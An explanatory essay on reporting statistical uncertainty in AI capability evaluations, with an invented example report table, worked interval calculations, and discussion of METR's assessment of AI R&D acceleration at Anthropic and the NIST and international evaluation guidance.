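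| Independent trials | Misses that count as failure | Chance that 95% intervals fail | Chance that 80% intervals fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 1% | 32% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 2% | 59% |
| 27 | 4 or more | 4% | 82% |
| 50 | 6 or more | 4% | 95% |

About 27 trials are enough for a reasonable test and 50 for a good one. With ten trials, intervals that hold only 80% of the time would probably pass. Telling 95% coverage from 90% would take more than 150 trials. These numbers apply to each band separately, so 50 trials spread over five bands test each one only weakly.

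The 26 AI models in METR's data do not provide 26 independent trials, because they all attempt the same long tasks. If the correlation between the models' results is 0.5, 26 trials give about as much information as two independent ones. The weakest models add even less, because they almost always fail long tasks and a curve that predicts this will nearly always be right. Including them would raise the average coverage and could hide intervals that miss the results of the strongest models.

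Evaluators therefore need trials from many different sets of tasks. WILD is public and has 27 benchmarks. A researcher could use other AI models' results to identify the hardest quarter of the questions in each benchmark, hide those questions, and predict a model's scores on them from its results on the rest. This would give somewhat fewer than 27 independent trials, because some of the benchmarks cover similar subjects. It would test predictions only for harder questions, so someone would have to build several separate suites of long tasks to test predictions for longer projects.

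## What an evaluation report should print

Until researchers have run such tests, evaluators can't say how reliable their intervals are for the hardest tasks. But they can show readers, on one page, which results come from many tasks, which come from a few, and which come from none.

### An invented one-page report

Everything in this example is invented, including the AI model, the tasks and the results. The page opens with what the evaluator tested: Model X in the version of 1 October 2026, with a command line, web access and up to 200 tool calls per task. The model attempted each task once. The headline follows:

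> In coding, Model X solved 95% of tasks that take people under an hour (95% interval 86–98%) and 60% of tasks that take one to four hours (42–75%). The test had only six tasks that take four to 16 hours, so Model X's success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The test had no tasks longer than 16 hours and no legal tasks.

Below it is a table with a row for each domain and a column for each difficulty band:

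| Domain | Under 1 hour | 1–4 hours | 4–16 hours | 16–64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 57 of 60 tasks, 95% (86–98%), measured | 18 of 30 tasks, 60% (42–75%), measured | 2 of 6 tasks, 33% (10–70%), bounded | 0 tasks, no estimate (0–70%), extrapolated |
| Law | 0 tasks, not tested | 0 tasks, not tested | 0 tasks, not tested | 0 tasks, not tested |

The last word in each cell is its status, which tells readers how to use the numbers:

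- "Measured" means that the interval is at most 35 points wide. Readers can quote the estimate, together with its interval.
- "Bounded" means that the cell has tasks but a wider interval. Readers should use the two limits and give the estimate little weight.
- "Extrapolated" means that the cell has no tasks, and that its range follows from other cells and a stated assumption. Here the assumption is that average success doesn't rise with task length, so the upper limit of 70% carries over from the band before.
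- "Not tested" means that the cell has no tasks and the evaluator has no assumption worth defending.

The 35-point limit is arbitrary, but the evaluator should set it before seeing any results, so that it isn't chosen to make a cell with a flattering result count as "measured". With this limit, 28 independent tasks are enough for a cell to count as "measured", whatever the success rate.

"Not tested" is better than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the evaluator ran the tasks and withheld the results.

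The intervals are Wilson intervals. Because the model attempted each task only once, they include both random variation in which tasks were in the test and the model's run-to-run variation.

A conventional report would pool the 96 coding tasks and print "80% (71–87%)". That figure is correct for new tasks with the same mix of lengths, but nearly two-thirds of the 96 take under an hour. A reader interested in day-long projects would learn almost nothing from the figure and might not realize it.

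### What the intervals omit

The page ends with a list of errors that the intervals leave out. A general warning that "results may vary" is useless, so each entry gives the likely direction of the error and, where possible, its size:

- Related tasks: the 96 tasks come from 40 families, so the intervals are too narrow. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they should be about 30% wider.
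- Task lengths: experts estimated the lengths of five of the six longest tasks. If the estimates are too high, those results belong in an easier band.
- Set-up: with twice as many tool calls, the model solved one of ten tasks that it had failed. Its rates with better tools are probably higher.
- Scoring: reviewers checked all 77 successes but none of the 19 failures. Some failed tasks may be broken, in which case the rates are too low.
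- Contamination: 20 of the 60 shortest tasks were public before the model's training, so 95% may be too high.

With a list like this, a reader can see that the errors aren't all in the same direction. The evaluator doesn't know enough to add them up into a single correction.

The wording also has to make clear what the hours refer to. METR, which also reports time horizons in hours, has had to explain that a time horizon is the amount of human labor an AI model can replace with 50% success, not how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do. "Tasks that take people four hours" is therefore less likely to be misread than "four-hour tasks".

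### Drawing the results

A chart of the same results plots success rate against task length. Each coding band has a point, a vertical bar showing the full interval, and the number of tasks printed beside it. The fitted curve is solid up to the longest task tested, say 14 hours. A vertical line labeled "longest task tested" marks that length. Beyond it, the chart shows a dashed line for each curve that fits about equally well, or a shaded area from 0% to 70% if the evaluator prefers not to choose curves.

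If time horizons are on the vertical axis, an error bar too tall to fit should end in an arrow with the upper limit printed next to it. METR's chart instead cuts off the bar for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's David Rein did warn about the uncertainty on Twitter, in a post quoted by Understanding AI: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Warnings like this should be printed on the chart itself, so that they are still there when people copy it.

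A report should use a different symbol, such as a hollow point, for any horizon longer than the longest task. Otherwise the estimate for the newest model, which usually attracts the most attention, looks as well measured as the earlier ones.

### Keeping judgment apart from statistics

Some errors can only be estimated by judgment. For example, an evaluator may suspect that a benchmark exaggerates progress but be unable to calculate by how much. Calibration laboratories combine judged errors with statistical ones in a single figure, which works when the judged part is small or experts mostly agree about it. In AI evaluation, the judged part may be larger than the statistical part and more disputed, so a report should show the two separately.

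METR did this in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, as METR titles it. The assessment separates subjective conclusions from empirical findings. Passages quoted by Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and figures in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), show how different the quantities are:

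| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, relative to its earlier growth | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | 95% confidence interval |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Judgment |
| Employees' own estimates of how much faster they work | Up to 12 times | Informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence |

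The judged range is wider partly because it allows for errors outside the index. Infobae lists some that METR mentions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But further automation of research could push the true figure higher.

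METR's separation of the statistical interval from its own judgment is a good model for other evaluators. A reader who thinks that METR is too worried about the benchmarks can keep the interval and discard the judgment. But METR gave no probability for the range from 1.3 to 3, and the meaning of the range depends heavily on that probability. Suppose METR's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, it is about a third wider than the statistical interval. If the chance is only 80%, the matching 95% range runs from about 1.04 to 3.7, so there might be almost no acceleration. METR could have given the probability in one sentence, such as "We think there is an 80% chance that the figure is between 1.3 and 3."

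Even the statistical interval depends on choices. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. The assumed start date of the faster growth can matter much more. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster growth began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The larger figure deserves little weight because it relies on only about two months of releases, but it shows why a report should state the choices behind its interval.

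METR researcher Kwa (2026) is unusually open about such choices. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa's calculation implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before and standard economic models apply. Because these assumptions are stated, a reader who doubts that the code is as good as before can discount the result. Kwa also warns at the top that this is a personal opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that an AI model checked the math but no second person did.

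### What the current guidance covers

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. The draft is for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its last part is about analyzing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three of the practices there:

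- Practice 3.1 covers statistical uncertainty. It distinguishes variation between a model's answers from variation between possible test questions, and notes that an analysis may leave out factors such as the prompt format.
- Practice 3.2 suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals.
- Practice 3.3 is about qualifying claims.

The invented page would fit well with all three. Item-level results that include each task's domain and length would be even more useful than the page, because readers could then choose their own bands.

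The Princeton researchers object to relying on a single run. They ran 14 models five times on each task and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably, and that difference matters to users. Readers of the invented page can't tell which kind of model it describes. An evaluator could run the six longest tasks four more times each to see whether the two successes were lucky, though this would hardly narrow the interval for new tasks.

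The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Its appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a footnote in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). External validity means that results carry over from the test to real conditions. A table that includes untested cells can help a developer see where it lacks this evidence. The table alone can't demonstrate external validity, because even a coding cell with many tasks may contain tasks unlike real coding work.

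The network's July 2026 guidance, from a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to check that a benchmark's difficulty range suits the purpose, to measure the parts of a capability separately, and to state what they have excluded. It also advises those who test the strongest models to watch for saturated benchmarks. These decisions determine the table's rows and columns. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator still has to decide what "2 of 6" means.

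STREAM is a proposed standard for how developers report evaluations in their model reports, initially for chemical and biological risks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a partial reporting framework that lacks a data format for individual runs. The paper proposes a record that combines information about the benchmark, the run and the model. The record would be filled in largely automatically from existing sources, because forms that evaluators have to complete by hand have never been widely adopted.

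Their audit of public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks suggests that following any of these documents would improve reporting. In 96.5% of cases, the published result lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce it. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Differences in set-up probably explain many of these gaps, and an interval based only on the number of questions would not account for those differences.

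### When a test no longer rules anything out

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model lacks a capability.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not believe that AI was making its research twice as fast, but it had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", as Benzinga (2026) reported. Lowering its confidence was the right response, but readers would have learned more from a line beside each saturated test, such as "Model solves almost all tasks, so this result sets no upper limit on the speed-up." According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR later examined the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

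When tests saturate, developers tend to ask their staff instead. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that an employee survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not criticize how Anthropic presented the evidence it had. Clear presentation makes weaknesses in the evidence easier to find, though it can't correct them.

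A report that uses survey answers should also define what they measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what a fourfold gain would mean. On one reading, AI would be as valuable to the company as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that kind very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may mean only that coding goes faster.

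The Mythos Preview card also reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, the far end of the difficulty range. The Wilson interval is 21–94%, so this cell's status on the invented page would be "bounded". The two successes show that the model can finish some projects of this length, which is important. They are only weak evidence that its 50% horizon is above 40 hours, although readers could easily take "two out of three" to show that.

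### Uncertainty at a safety threshold

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if Model X can solve at least half of the coding tasks of a certain length. For tasks under an hour, the whole interval is above 50%, so the developer can conclude that Model X meets this threshold. For tasks of one to four hours, the interval is 42–75%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the threshold.

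The number of tasks needed depends on how close the model's success rate is to the 50% threshold. If a model solves four out of four tasks, the Wilson lower limit is already 51%. A model that solves 60% needs nearly 100 tasks before the lower limit passes 50%. If the decision depends on the one-to-four-hour band, an evaluator with money for 70 more tasks should therefore add them there. Adding them to the shortest band would narrow the interval around 95% without changing the decision.

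To show that a model is below the threshold, the developer needs an upper limit below it. In the four-to-16-hour band, the estimate is 33% but the upper limit is 70%, so the results don't support a claim of "below 50%". If the model kept solving a third of the tasks, the developer would need 30 more long tasks to bring the upper limit just under 50%, at 12 of 36 solved. A developer who can't get them should treat the model as if it might be over the threshold, since any harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

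Even then, the upper limit applies only to the set-up tested. The network's guidance warns that evaluators may badly underestimate a model without effective elicitation, which means getting it to perform as well as it can. NIST's draft notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behavior instead of the average. For a safety threshold, the evaluator should therefore compute the limit from the strongest set-up available.

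Anthropic's own threshold, two years of progress in one year, lies inside both of METR's ranges, and people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. In August, Anthropic thought it was still below the threshold. Zvi reports that Cotra concluded after METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. The answer depends partly on whether the threshold counts all progress or only AI's contribution. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times, which is below the threshold. Such a threshold needs a written rule for which figure counts and what happens when the interval includes the threshold, and that rule is much easier to agree on before the results arrive.

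### One number, selective reading and secrecy

Many readers want a single number, some with good reason. Evaluation results are increasingly used in certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, as The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out, and many of the people who use them there have no technical background. An underwriter comparing 50 models, for example, can't study a table for each one.

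A single number is fine if its weights suit the purpose. Model X scores 80% if every coding task counts equally, but 63% (with an interval of very roughly 49–77%) if the three tested bands count equally. An insurer whose customers mostly use the model for long projects should want the lower figure. The evaluator can print the number and its weights, with the table below. Reuel and colleagues similarly offer separate views for researchers and policy readers, in which a reader can trace a total back to the results behind it. No weighting can include law, and the evaluator has to state this in the same sentence as the number.

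The objection about selective reading is harder to answer. Given an interval of 10–70%, a salesperson can write "up to 70%" and a critic can write "as low as 10%", both citing the same interval. But reporting only the 33% estimate would make the result look far more certain than it is. Evaluators can at least make misuse more visible by putting both limits in the same sentence and stating in advance that claims of usefulness should rely on the lower limit and claims of safety on the upper one. Some readers will still quote only the limit that suits them, but an advertisement that says "up to 70%" would then contradict the evaluator's instructions.

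Reporting the counts costs nothing, because every evaluator already has them, but improving a cell's status is expensive. To guarantee "measured" status for the four-to-16-hour coding cell, the evaluator would need 22 more tasks. If those tasks take eight hours on average, having four people attempt each one at METR's rate of $50 an hour would cost about $35,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. "Bounded" is a respectable result for an evaluator who can't afford this.

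Publishing a table needn't expose private tasks either. Scale AI and the NIST center behind AI 800-2 built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers, but it has published an average accuracy of about 50% and a best score of about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A count for each kind of question would reveal no more about the wording than those scores do. Item-level results are riskier, but evaluators can replace the questions with code numbers and still let others recompute the intervals.

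Sometimes the results themselves are sensitive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks. That is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding how large and how certain the speed-up is. METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates.

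Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, as a result, outsiders mostly can't tell how convincing the data are. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it used that right. Other evaluators could do the same in the table by adding a fifth status, "withheld", for cells where results exist but readers can't see them. An auditor with access to those results could then check that they are consistent with the headline.
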